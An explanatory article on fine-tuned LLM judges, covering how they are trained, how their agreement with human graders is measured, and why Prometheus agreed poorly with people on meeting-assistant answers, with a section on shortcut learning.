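# Domain shift in fine-tuned LLM judges: why agreement with human graders falls on unfamiliar material

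## How a fine-tuned judge is made and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to check whether a new version of a product answers better than the last one, and to supply the reward when training a model further. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that judges from instructions alone. To make a fine-tuned judge, developers take an existing model, usually a fairly small one, and adjust its weights by training it on thousands of graded responses.

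Fine-tuned judges tend to agree well with human graders on material that resembles their training examples, but agreement can drop sharply on other material. On questions about anonymised meetings, scores from Prometheus, an open fine-tuned judge, had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 with human scores, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Domain shift is a difference between a judge's training data and the data it meets in use. How much it lowers agreement depends on how the judge was made and how agreement is defined.

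### Why people train judges

A large commercial model can grade responses, but its owner charges for every call, receives whatever text the user sends, and can change the model without notice, which makes earlier evaluations impossible to repeat. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives all three problems as reasons for training a separate judge. A small local judge can also be fast. The smallest *JudgeLM* model (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) has 7 billion parameters and grades 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight A100 GPUs.

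Hospitals, law firms and companies with recordings of internal meetings have the strongest privacy reasons to keep their text away from an outside provider, so they are likely to want a local judge. But their text is probably also the least like the public data used to train judges.

### The three training steps

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) divides making a judge into collecting data, designing a prompt and fine-tuning. The data consist of instructions (the questions or requests), responses to them, and grades. These can come from quite different sources, as three early judges show.

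For PandaLM, Wang and colleagues drew instructions from Alpaca 52K, a public set of synthetic requests. The responses came from five models of about 7 billion parameters each, among them LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B, all tuned on the same data with the same settings. GPT-3.5 then compared the responses in pairs and wrote a verdict with a short reason. It sometimes gave a different verdict when the two responses swapped places, so the team removed those cases, which left 300,000 examples.

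The JudgeLM paper sampled 105,000 questions from four public collections and gathered answers from 11 open models. GPT-4 scored random pairs of answers and explained its scores. The paper used 100,000 of these questions to train the judge and kept the rest for testing.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced Auto-J in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*. They started from public datasets in which people had already chosen between two responses, including votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. They sorted the questions into 58 scenarios, such as email writing or code, wrote criteria for each, and had GPT-4 judge the responses by those criteria. For pairwise comparisons, they kept only the judgments in which GPT-4 agreed with the human label. The resulting dataset was small, with 3,436 comparisons and 960 single responses with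 a rating. Huang and colleagues list Auto-J's grades as human, which is only partly accurate because GPT-4 wrote the judgments and people's votes were used to filter them.

The next step is to write the prompt template, a fixed wording into which a program inserts each question and its responses. The template also sets the form of the verdict. The judge either scores a single response (pointwise grading) or picks the better of two, sometimes with the option of a tie (pairwise comparison). PandaLM does only pairwise comparison. JudgeLM scores both responses and picks the one with the higher score. Auto-J has one template for each format.

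Fine-tuning itself is ordinary next-token training. Write x for the filled-in template and y for the grader's output, a string of tokens (word fragments) y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this loss small:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the judge gives higher probability to the text that the original grader produced. It contains no separate term for whether a response is good. If the grader had a habit, such as favouring whichever answer comes first, the judge will tend to pick it up. For this reason, the training data for JudgeLM and Auto-J includes copies of the pairwise examples with the responses in swapped order.

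For PandaLM and JudgeLM, agreement with people depends on how closely the judge copies its teacher model and how closely the teacher agrees with people. PandaLM's teacher, GPT-3.5, matched the human labels on only 63% of PandaLM's test set. PandaLM-7B matched 59%, and a 70-billion-parameter version matched 67%, about the same as GPT-4, so a judge can agree with people somewhat more than its teacher does. Zhu and colleagues report more than 90% agreement between JudgeLM and GPT-4 and compare this with 82% agreement among people on another benchmark. The comparison makes JudgeLM look better than it should, because the first number measures imitation of GPT-4, and a judge could copy GPT-4 perfectly while sharing all its disagreements with people.

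### What a judge reads

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write a pairwise judge as a function (Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V). It takes a question and two responses and returns a verdict V, with an optional explanation C. They treat questions and responses as draws from separate distributions, so that either can change while the other stays put. Many judges read more than this, and every part of the input can depart from the training data:

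- The question. PandaLM trained on general-purpose requests; a user may ask it about contract law.
- The response. PandaLM's training responses all came from five small models of 2023, which write quite differently from current ones.
- A source text, when the task is to summarise or answer from a document. A meeting transcript may carry placeholders such as [PERSON3] where names used to be.
- A reference answer. Zhu and colleagues found that judges trained without reference answers did poorly when given them, and the reverse. They called this format bias and treated it by randomly dropping the reference from training examples.
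- A rubric, meaning a written description of what each score means. Prometheus reads one with every response. Auto-J does not: Li and colleagues showed their criteria to GPT-4 but left them out of Auto-J's input, so the standard sits in the weights, where a user cannot edit it.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A judge can go wrong on unfamiliar material because the inputs look different or because people grade that material differently. Let P(x) be the distribution of inputs and P(y | x) the distribution of human grades for a given input. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same, and concept shift is a change in P(y | x).

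An estate agent who has learned to price city flats faces covariate shift when they start valuing farmhouses for the same buyers, with the same tastes. The properties are unfamiliar, but what makes a property worth more has not changed. The agent faces concept shift if they stay with city flats and half the buyers start working from home. A spare room then adds more to the price, so the correct prices for the same flats change.

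For a judge, covariate shift might mean going from chatbot answers to meeting summaries that people grade by the same standard. Concept shift might mean going from casual users to pharmacists, who fail an answer for a missing warning that casual users would never look for. The difference affects how to repair the judge. Under covariate shift, the old grades are still correct but cover the wrong kind of material. Under concept shift, some of the old grades are now wrong, and training on more of the same data will make the judge more confident in its mistakes. Real changes of domain often involve both.

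### Measures of agreement

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human or other trusted labels, which is called meta-evaluation. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match, but it can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human preferences over 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, on five criteria. On safety, people called 94.6% of the pairs a tie. Across all criteria, a rule that always gives the most common label, without reading the responses, scored 66.0% accuracy, while GPT-5 scored 65.6%. On macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, GPT-5 scored 46.8 and the rule scored 28.3.

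Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Two graders who each pass 90% of answers without reading them will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa will be 0.

For scores there are correlations. Pearson's r measures how nearly the judge's scores x and the human scores y fall on a rising straight line:

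r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's τ is the number of response pairs that the judge and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant, τ_b, adjusts for ties. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) reports ρ and τ alongside a measure closely related to τ, pairwise accuracy, which it calculates by turning scores into preferences and counting how many match the human ones.

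Suppose people and a judge both score five responses out of ten, and the judge is three points too harsh every time.

| Response | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 1 |

Pearson, Spearman and Kendall all equal 1, and pairwise accuracy is 100%, yet the judge never gives the right score. The mean absolute error is 3 points, and kappa on the exact scores is −0.14, slightly worse than chance. Quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones, is 0.50. If the pass mark is 6, people pass three responses and the judge passes one. They agree on three of the five verdicts, or 60%, compared with 44% expected by chance, so kappa on the verdicts is 0.29. If the judge instead gave 9, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the order would still match and Spearman and Kendall would stay at 1, but Pearson would fall to 0.93 because the gaps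 between scores would no longer match.

Constant harshness matters in practice in fields with a pass mark, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports mean absolute error and a pass/fail kappa alongside the correlations. Conversely, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) points out that a judge can have a low average error and still fail to separate good work from poor. If every human mark is a 7 or an 8, a judge that gives every answer 7.5 is only half a point off each time.

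Each of these numbers should be compared with the agreement between human graders, because people disagree with each other too. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), pairs of human graders had an average kappa of 0.80, and a judge counted as human-like if it came within one standard deviation of that. PandaLM's graders reached about 0.85, but only after Wang and colleagues had removed the examples on which the graders disagreed most, cutting the test set from 2,500 to about 1,000. A judge would have struggled with the removed examples, so the remaining set is easier.

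### Item-level and system-level agreement

All the measures above can apply to individual responses, which gives an item-level correlation, or to the average scores and ranking of whole models, which gives system-level agreement. The two can be far apart. Auto-J's ratings of single responses correlated at 0.57 with GPT-4's ratings. When Li and colleagues averaged its ratings for each of 53 models on a public leaderboard, the correlation with GPT-4's ranking was 0.96. (GPT-4 is the yardstick in both cases, so neither number concerns people.)

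Averaging explains much of the gap. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on a share w of questions, and the judge flips each human verdict at random with probability e. The judge's win rate for X is then

w(1 − 2e) + e

With w = 0.65 and e = 0.3, X's measured win rate is 0.56. The judge is wrong on 30% of the items, but X still wins more than half of them, so with enough questions the ranking comes out right. Random error below 50% moves the win rate towards one half but never past it. Systematic error, such as a bias towards Y's style, can move it past one half, so Y may come out ahead however many questions there are.

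Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement on both individual items and the ranking of systems, using the same human votes from 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Their five judges were prompted, not fine-tuned, but the measures are calculated the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an item-level kappa of 0.27 and a Kendall's τ of 0.89 with the human ranking, which means it misordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a τ of 0.17, and misordered 15 pairs. The median τ was 0.67, although Han and Kim had predicted that it would exceed 0.8. Item-level errors therefore mostly cancelled out in the ranking for some judges but not for others. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) adds that how a judge ranks against other judges can depend on which level the test uses.

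A low item-level correlation in a new domain therefore means that the judge's individual grades are risky to act on, but the judge might still rank models correctly there.

### Why an in-domain test set cannot reveal domain shift

An in-domain test set consists of held-out examples produced in the same way as the training data. PandaLM's test questions came from a separate, human-written collection, and people graded the responses, but those responses came from the same five models as its training responses. JudgeLM's test questions came from the same set of 105,000 questions as its training questions. Most of Auto-J's test pairs came from the same pool as its training pairs and covered the same 58 scenarios.

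A held-out test from the same source as the training data gives a good estimate of the judge's average error on that kind of input, but very different rules can have the same error there. If the longer answer were always the better one in the training data, a judge that weighs content and a judge that counts words would give identical verdicts on every held-out example. More examples from the same source could not distinguish them, but the two judges would disagree on the first short, correct answer from another source. When Huang and colleagues swapped test sets among four fine-tuned judges, performance fell heavily where the grading format was unfamiliar.

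Wang and colleagues also tested PandaLM on less familiar material, using questions from a law-school admission test and two biomedical datasets, PubMedQA and BioASQ. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave the expected verdict in 47%, 62% and 52% of cases, respectively. They took this as a sign of robustness, since guessing among win, lose and tie would give about 33%. But because time was short, they used GPT-4 to supply the expected verdicts, and people checked only 30 BioASQ samples. The experiment changed both the subject matter and the source of the labels, so its results cannot show how much agreement with people changed.

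### Fine-tuned judges in 2026

Newer models have largely replaced these early judges in research comparisons. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own 14-billion-parameter judge against models of up to 70 billion parameters, including CompassJudger-2, DeepSeek-GRM, Think-J and Skywork-Critic. Salesforce trained its FARE judges, introduced in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), on 2.5 million examples across five evaluation tasks. Prometheus 2, the successor to Prometheus, still appears in some studies. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) included it while arguing that most specialised judges are too limited for general use.

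Fine-tuned judges are now often used to train other models. NVIDIA trained a judge partly on Chatbot Arena votes to supply rewards for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes using a fine-tuned 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare pairs of responses. A wrong verdict from such a judge affects the behaviour of the model being trained. In applied fields, prompted judges are still more common than fine-tuned ones. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted 49 studies, of which 36 used a GPT-family judge and 11 used supervised fine-tuning.

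## The meeting-assistant study in which Prometheus disagreed with human graders

The first version of Prometheus, released in 2023, had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 with human graders on questions about meetings. In its developers' own test, the correlation was 0.897. The two tests used very different material, and the way the developers made Prometheus may explain why the correlation was so high in theirs.

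### How Prometheus learned to grade

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wanted a judge that could apply any rubric a user gave it, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to one's boss. They wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand these to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, and a reference answer worth the top score of 5 for each instruction. It also wrote five more responses to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 graded responses.

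Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write a response that would earn a given score, such as 2, and used that score as the grade, rather than having GPT-4 grade existing responses. This let them collect exactly 20,000 examples of each score and keep most responses near 200 tokens whatever their score, so that Prometheus would not learn to reward length. The drawback is that every weak response in the training data came from a strong model trying to write a weak one. A small model that has lost track of an hour-long conversation probably makes other kinds of mistakes.

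Kim and colleagues built Prometheus by fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Prometheus reads an instruction, a response, a reference answer and a rubric, then writes feedback followed by a score from 1 to 5. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter version without a reference answer, its correlation with the intended scores on new rubrics fell from 0.85 to 0.63.

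### The developers' own tests

Human graders scored 45 items. Some came from Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, two public sets of 80 chat questions each, and the rest from Feedback Bench, which Kim and colleagues had made by the same procedure as the training data. Prometheus-13B's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with the graders' scores, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.882. The sample left out maths and coding, where Kim and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 was still hard to beat. Even with only 45 items, the 95% interval for Prometheus-13B's correlation would run from about 0.82 to 0.94 if the items were independent, so chance alone cannot account for a later result near 0.25.

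A larger test used 50 new rubrics with 1,000 new instructions. GPT-4 wrote each response to deserve a particular score, and Prometheus-13B's grades correlated with these intended scores at 0.860, compared with 0.861 on rubrics from its training data. This is decent evidence that Prometheus can follow a rubric it wasn't trained on. But the test was still in-domain, because the rubrics and responses were produced in the same way as the training set. GPT-4 reached only 0.743 when it graded the same responses in the ordinary way. Prometheus did better because it had trained on 100,000 examples of how GPT-4 writes a response meant to deserve a 2 or a 4.

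The correlations were much lower on questions from other sources. Prometheus-13B's scores correlated at 0.47 with GPT-4's on each of Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK, a benchmark in which responses to 200 varied prompts are graded on 12 qualities such as factuality and conciseness. Kim and colleagues suspected that differences in the instructions caused the drop. Instructions in the training data are long and detailed (in one, a city planner describes a traffic problem), while the benchmark questions are short, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics.

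In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) compared the original judge's scores with human scores on FLASK and found a correlation of 0.449, half the value from the 45 items. So a good part of the drop appears even on general chat questions, without any meeting material.

### The meeting study

*ELITR-Bench* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2025) presents a benchmark for meeting assistants, which answer questions for people who missed a meeting. Its transcripts come from the existing ELITR Minuting Corpus. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, and people lightly corrected them. The corpus's creators also replaced the names of people, projects and organisations with placeholders. The English meetings are about computer science, mainly language technology, and most meetings in the corpus last around an hour.

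The test set has eight meetings and 130 questions, of which 57 ask what or why, 45 who, 20 when and 8 how many. Thonet and colleagues wrote the questions and the reference answers by hand. Many of the questions need only a short answer. One asks who is going to register for the [PROJECT2] conference, and the whole reference answer is [PERSON3].

The benchmark's main purpose was to compare 12 assistants, with GPT-4 as the judge. To check that judge, the team took the answers of three assistants of different quality: GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and LongAlpaca-7B. That gave 390 responses, and four evaluators scored all of them:

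- GPT-4, in a version from June 2023, using a rubric with scores from 1 to 10.
- Prometheus-13B, using a version of the rubric with scores from 1 to 5, which the team then doubled.
- An expert, one of the three authors, using the 10-point rubric.
- Crowdworkers, also using the 10-point rubric. Ten people graded the answers for each meeting, and the team averaged their scores.

The average scores were as follows.

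| Evaluator | GPT-4's answers | Vicuna-13B's answers | LongAlpaca-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7.93 | 6.19 | 4.55 |
| Crowd | 7.21 | 5.80 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 8.33 | 6.69 | 5.57 |
| Prometheus | 5.68 | 4.80 | 4.46 |

Across the individual responses, Prometheus had a Pearson correlation of 0.24 with the expert, 0.28 with the crowd and 0.26 with GPT-4. GPT-4 correlated at 0.82 with the expert and 0.78 with the crowd. The expert and the crowd correlated at 0.89 with each other.

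The 0.89 agreement between the crowdworkers and the expert is probably somewhat too high, because Thonet and colleagues discarded annotations that were too inconsistent with the expert's scores and hired replacement workers. But GPT-4 wasn't selected this way and still came close to both sets of human scores. Prometheus's disagreement therefore can't be put down to an unclear human standard, since another judge could follow it.

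### How precise the correlation is

A correlation has a skewed sampling distribution, so the usual way to put an interval around one is to transform it first:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of Fisher's z is about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.25 and n = 390, z is 0.255 and its standard error is 0.051. The 95% interval for z is 0.156 to 0.355, which converts back to correlations of about 0.15 to 0.34. The differences between 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 are therefore small enough to be sampling error.

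This interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes 390 unrelated responses, but the study had 130 questions with three answers each. If Prometheus misreads a reference answer, it will probably misgrade all three answers to that question. In the worst case, the three answers would provide no more information than one, and the interval with n = 130 would be about 0.08 to 0.40. The questions also come from only eight meetings, which could widen the interval further. Even so, no reasonable widening would bring it close to GPT-4's 0.78.

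### Why the correct ranking is weak evidence

All four evaluators put the assistants in the same order. This fits the idea that errors on individual responses can cancel out in averages, but the test was very easy, because a random order of three assistants would be right one time in six and these three were far apart in quality. The expert put LongAlpaca 1.64 points below Vicuna, while Prometheus put it only 0.34 points below (0.17 on the 5-point scale it actually used). Prometheus could easily have put two assistants of more similar quality in the wrong order.

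Part of the 0.24 correlation between Prometheus and the expert also comes from telling the assistants apart. The published counts of the expert's scores imply a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If Prometheus's doubled scores had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, which is a guess, differences between the assistants' averages would account for 30% to 45% of the covariance between Prometheus and the expert. The correlation among answers from a single assistant would then be only 0.15 to 0.19, so Prometheus would be very little help in finding one assistant's bad answers.

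### The explanation the study offered

Thonet and colleagues suggested that domain shift was the cause: Prometheus had trained on other kinds of text, so the meeting questions and placeholders might have confused it. They offered this hypothesis in one sentence and did not test it. As future work, they proposed putting invented names back into the transcripts to see how the assistants' answers would change. They did not explain how the unfamiliar material might have affected the judge. One possibility is that a model has trouble telling [PERSON1] from [PERSON11].

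Prometheus graded the answers without the meeting transcripts, which average 12,600 tokens and are full of false starts and recognition errors. The evaluation prompt contained the question, the response, the reference answer and the rubric. Thonet and colleagues explain that they left the transcript out because the question and reference answer should be enough. It could hardly have fitted anyway, since Kim and colleagues trained Prometheus on at most 4,096 tokens of input and output together. The length and noise of a transcript could therefore affect the grading only through the answers that the assistants wrote.

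So the cause of Prometheus's disagreement with the human graders was in a few short pieces of text. The layout was close to the training layout, with the same four parts in the same order, but the content was quite different. In training, a reference answer was usually a full, GPT-4-style reply with multiple paragraphs or a list. Here it could be a single placeholder, and the grade depended on whether the response contained that placeholder and how much else it said. This grading task would have been unfamiliar to Prometheus even with ordinary names in place of the placeholders.

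### Rival explanations

Prometheus's 5-point rubric may have lowered its correlation with the expert because it lacks two levels of the 10-point rubric. On the 10-point rubric, a 2 is for a response that wrongly says there is not enough information to answer, and a 9 is for one that contains the reference answer but adds unnecessary material. The expert gave 29 responses a 2 and 126 a 9, so 40% of the responses fell on levels that Prometheus did not have. Doubling the scores cannot lower a Pearson correlation, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by a constant.

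Suppose a judge agreed with the expert on every response but had to use the 5-point rubric, so that each 2 became a 1 and each 9 became a 4. Its scores would still correlate with the expert's at 0.98. If it chose randomly between 4 and 5 for the 9s, the correlation would be 0.97. The missing levels therefore lower the correlation by a few hundredths at most. The new rubric's wording might have lowered it more, because it combines correctness and brevity, but the study did not test another wording.

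Prometheus's average scores for the three assistants lie within 1.2 points of each other, and the expert's within 3.4. Compressing all of a judge's scores towards the middle by the same proportion would not change its correlation with the expert's scores. The correlation would fall if Prometheus had given nearly every response a 2 or a 3, because good and bad answers would then receive the same score. But the similar averages may also be a result of poor judging rather than a cause of the low correlation, since a judge whose scores have little to do with quality, for whatever reason, will give every assistant a similar average.

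General harshness doesn't explain the disagreement either. In the developers' own study, people who preferred GPT-4's feedback to Prometheus's mostly complained that Prometheus was too critical. But a judge that was simply strict would have marked down the meeting answers of all three models. Prometheus's score for GPT-4 was 2.25 points below the expert's, while its score for LongAlpaca was only 0.09 below.

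A weak base model could explain Prometheus's low correlation with human graders, and this explanation is hard to dismiss. Llama-2-Chat-13B was a poor judge before Kim and colleagues trained it to make Prometheus. With prompting alone, its correlation with GPT-4's scores was −0.02 on MT Bench, and its correlation with human scores on FLASK was 0.263. Thonet and colleagues did not run it on the meeting answers. If it had also scored 0.24 there, fine-tuning would have added nothing outside its domain, whereas a score of zero would mean that fine-tuning helped even on meetings and that the low result mainly reflects a weak starting point. The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't show which is true, because GPT-4 is far more capable than Prometheus and also lacks its specialised training.

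Some evidence suggests that Prometheus's weakness as a judge does not fully explain its low agreement with human graders on the meeting answers. On FLASK, GPT-4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.679 and Prometheus's at 0.449. On the meeting answers, GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.82 while Prometheus's fell to 0.24. The meeting answers seem to have been easier to grade, at least for a strong judge, and a judge that was merely weak should have benefited too. Prometheus's drop therefore points to a mismatch with the material, but only tentatively, because the human graders, the rubrics and the version of GPT-4 also differed between the two benchmarks.

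### Prometheus 2 and material with ordinary names

The successor shows how much a better base model can do. For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues started from two newer open models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. They kept the original 100,000 graded responses and added 200,000 pairwise comparisons, which they made by pairing up responses to the same instruction and having GPT-4 describe the differences. They trained one copy of the model on single scores and another on comparisons, then merged the two. In the simplest form of merging, each weight in the final judge is an average of the corresponding weights in the two copies:

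θ = αθ_score + (1 − α)θ_pair

The merged judge did better than one trained on both kinds of data together. For the smaller model, the average correlation with GPT-4 on the three outside benchmarks was 0.62 after merging and 0.49 after joint training.

On FLASK, the smaller and larger versions of Prometheus 2 had correlations of 0.545 and 0.555 with human scores. Mixtral, prompted but not fine-tuned, reached 0.420, close to the original Prometheus at 0.449, so the base model accounted for much of the improvement between versions. But a gap between familiar and unfamiliar material remained, because the larger Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.898 with the intended scores on Feedback Bench, which was familiar.

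Thonet and colleagues tested only the original Prometheus, so it is unclear how its successor, Prometheus 2, would grade the meeting answers. News summaries could help isolate the effect of placeholders, because they are also short texts about people and organisations but use real names. If Prometheus 2 agreed poorly with human graders on news summaries, placeholders could not be the only problem.

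Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, ran Prometheus 2 on news summaries but did not measure its agreement with people, so their result does not show that agreement was poor. Prometheus 2 compared ten models' summaries on a sample of 50 items from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, and the researchers ranked the models by how often each won. Their "true" ranking came from comparing the models' summaries with the dataset's reference summaries. On a measure of ranking overlap where 1 is perfect, Prometheus 2 scored 0.806 and their own two methods scored 0.835 and 0.841. The differences are about the size of the standard deviations, which were 0.04 to 0.07. Their methods also had an advantage because they scored summaries by counting shared word pairs, which suits a ranking based on reference texts. A good summary worded differently from the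 reference would do badly in such a ranking but might still please a human reader.

Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, come closer to testing how the judge handles wrong names. They introduced errors into CNN/Daily Mail summaries and traced how the smaller Prometheus 2 arrived at its ratings. When they swapped a name or other entity for a different one, the judge settled on a rating of 1 out of 5, while for most other kinds of error it settled on 4. So Prometheus 2 can react strongly to a wrong name when the names are ordinary. But Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs in which the error had changed the rating, so their results don't measure how often the judge misses a wrong name. They also did not compare its ratings with people's.

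*OpenScholar* (2024), a study of systems that answer questions from scientific papers, contains the one direct report of disagreement with people on material outside meetings. A variant of Prometheus 2 sometimes gave much higher scores for relevance than people did, especially to answers from GPT-4o. The variant worked well for organisation and coverage, but the team switched to the standard Prometheus 2 for relevance. On the meeting answers, the original Prometheus had instead scored the best assistant too low. The versions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a correction worked out on one kind of material may make a judge's scores worse on another.

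## What fine-tuning teaches a judge

Prometheus predicted GPT-4's intended scores well but predicted people's scores on the meeting answers badly. Fine-tuning may produce this pattern by teaching a judge to rely on shortcuts, features that predict the grade in the training data but not elsewhere. Length, fluency and tidy formatting are common candidates.

### How training rewards shortcuts

The training loss is the same whether a judge matches the original grader's verdict by checking the answer or by relying on its length.

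Suppose that the longer response is the better one in 90% of the training pairs. The judge can also compare the content of the two responses, but only imperfectly, and this comparison gives the right verdict in 80% of pairs. If the two clues go wrong independently, the lowest loss comes from adding their log-odds, with a plus sign for a clue that favours response A and a minus sign for one that favours response B:

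ln[P(A is better) / P(B is better)] = ± ln(0.9/0.1) ± ln(0.8/0.2) = ± 2.20 ± 1.39

The judge gives length more weight than content, so it follows length whenever the two conflict. On a held-out test from the same source, it is right 90% of the time, compared with the 80% it would get from content alone. On other material it compares content as well as before, but its accuracy falls to 50% where length is unrelated to quality and to 0% where the worse response is always longer.

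An easy shortcut, such as judging by length, can also slow the learning of anything harder. Logistic regression is a simple model of how this happens. Let y be 1 if A is better and 0 if B is, and let p be the judge's probability for A. Each training example changes the weight on a feature x in proportion to (y − p)x. Once length has brought p close to y on most examples, the changes become small, and comparing content more carefully would improve the judge's predictions on those examples only slightly.

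When every training example uses the same template, the sentence asking for a rating of helpfulness cannot help predict which responses got high grades. A judge that ignores this sentence can reach the same training loss as one that follows it, and its grades may not change when a user rewrites the sentence to ask about safety.

Developers can balance the training data against shortcuts they know of, as Prometheus's developers did with length, but not against ones they haven't noticed.

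### The case for a task-specific classifier

In their study, first released in 2024 and published in revised form in 2025, Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a judge into a task-specific classifier. By this they mean a model that sorts inputs like its training data into grades but has lost its general ability to follow instructions. They took the training data of JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus and trained three kinds of judge on each:

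- Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, which learned to write its verdict as text in the usual way.
- Vicuna-7B with a classification head, meaning a new final layer that outputs only a label or a score in place of the layer that predicts the next word.
- DeBERTaV3-large, a model about a twentieth of Vicuna's size that reads text but does not write it, also with a classification head.

The table gives their results on the matching test sets, with prompted GPT-4 for comparison. The Prometheus column shows the correlation with the intended scores on the in-domain part of that test.

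| Judge | JudgeLM test, accuracy | PandaLM test, accuracy | Auto-J test, agreement | Prometheus test, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing its verdict | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, classification head | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classification head | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Vicuna's ability to write text added almost nothing, and the far smaller DeBERTa did about as well on three of the four tests. Huang and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's poor result on the fourth, Auto-J, to its 512-token input limit. Accuracy slightly overstates DeBERTa's performance on the PandaLM test. Its F1 score there, which falls when a judge misses the rarer verdicts, was 52, compared with 61 for the text-writing Vicuna.

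The three judges also gave similar scores to individual responses. On the Prometheus test set, their scores correlated with one another at 0.954 to 0.977, but with GPT-4's at only 0.62 to 0.63. Judges that all track the intended scores will agree to some extent, and if two judges' errors were unrelated, their correlation would be roughly the product of their separate correlations with those scores. For the two Vicunas, that product is 0.826 × 0.846, or 0.70, well below the 0.961 that Huang and colleagues observed. For the text-writing Vicuna and GPT-4, it is 0.61, close to the observed 0.63. So the trained judges shared most of their errors with one another and hardly any with GPT-4.

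Models can still make the same errors without relying on the same shortcuts. Some of the responses GPT-4 wrote to earn a 2 presumably deserved a 3. Three careful readers would all give such a response a 3, and the test would mark all three wrong. Any models that predicted these grades as well as the text allows would agree closely, whatever they based their predictions on. DeBERTa's results show that a small model can do well on these tests, which makes a high score weak evidence of careful judging, but they don't show that Vicuna used the same features.

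### Moving a cue to see whether a judge depends on it

A more direct test changes one suspected cue while keeping the correct answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) does this with judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step where the agent went wrong. The 311 runs came from an agent that does household chores in a text game. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to put away before finding one.

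The benchmark's creators inserted each error by adding an instruction at one step and then letting the agent continue. In the resulting logs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stops at the step with the error. A rule that ignores the content of the reasoning and picks the last step that has any therefore identifies the error step 99.7% of the time.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B twice each, producing four judges. All four found the error in at least 99.7% of runs on tasks they had not trained on, compared with 58.8% for prompted GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then filled the empty reasoning fields after each error with plausible sentences about the task. Detection rates fell to 2.3% and 0.6% for the two Qwen2.5-1.5B judges, and to 64.0% and 68.8% for the two Qwen3-8B judges. The rate for Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning fell only from 51.4% to 46.9%.

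The trained judges clearly depended on where the reasoning stopped. The larger ones still beat their untrained base model after the change, but they may have been using other cues, because a simple classifier that weighed the words of each step, without comparing steps, scored 91.0% on the altered runs. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a judge a shortcut that its base model does not use. But it covers only one dataset, which has an unusually strong cue, and the correct answers were the locations of planted errors rather than human opinions about quality.

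### Pairs whose worse response looks better

The nearest equivalent for judges of chat responses is LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). They built its 419 pairs of responses to separate good responses from ones that only look good. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other does not. Experts agreed on which was which 94% of the time.

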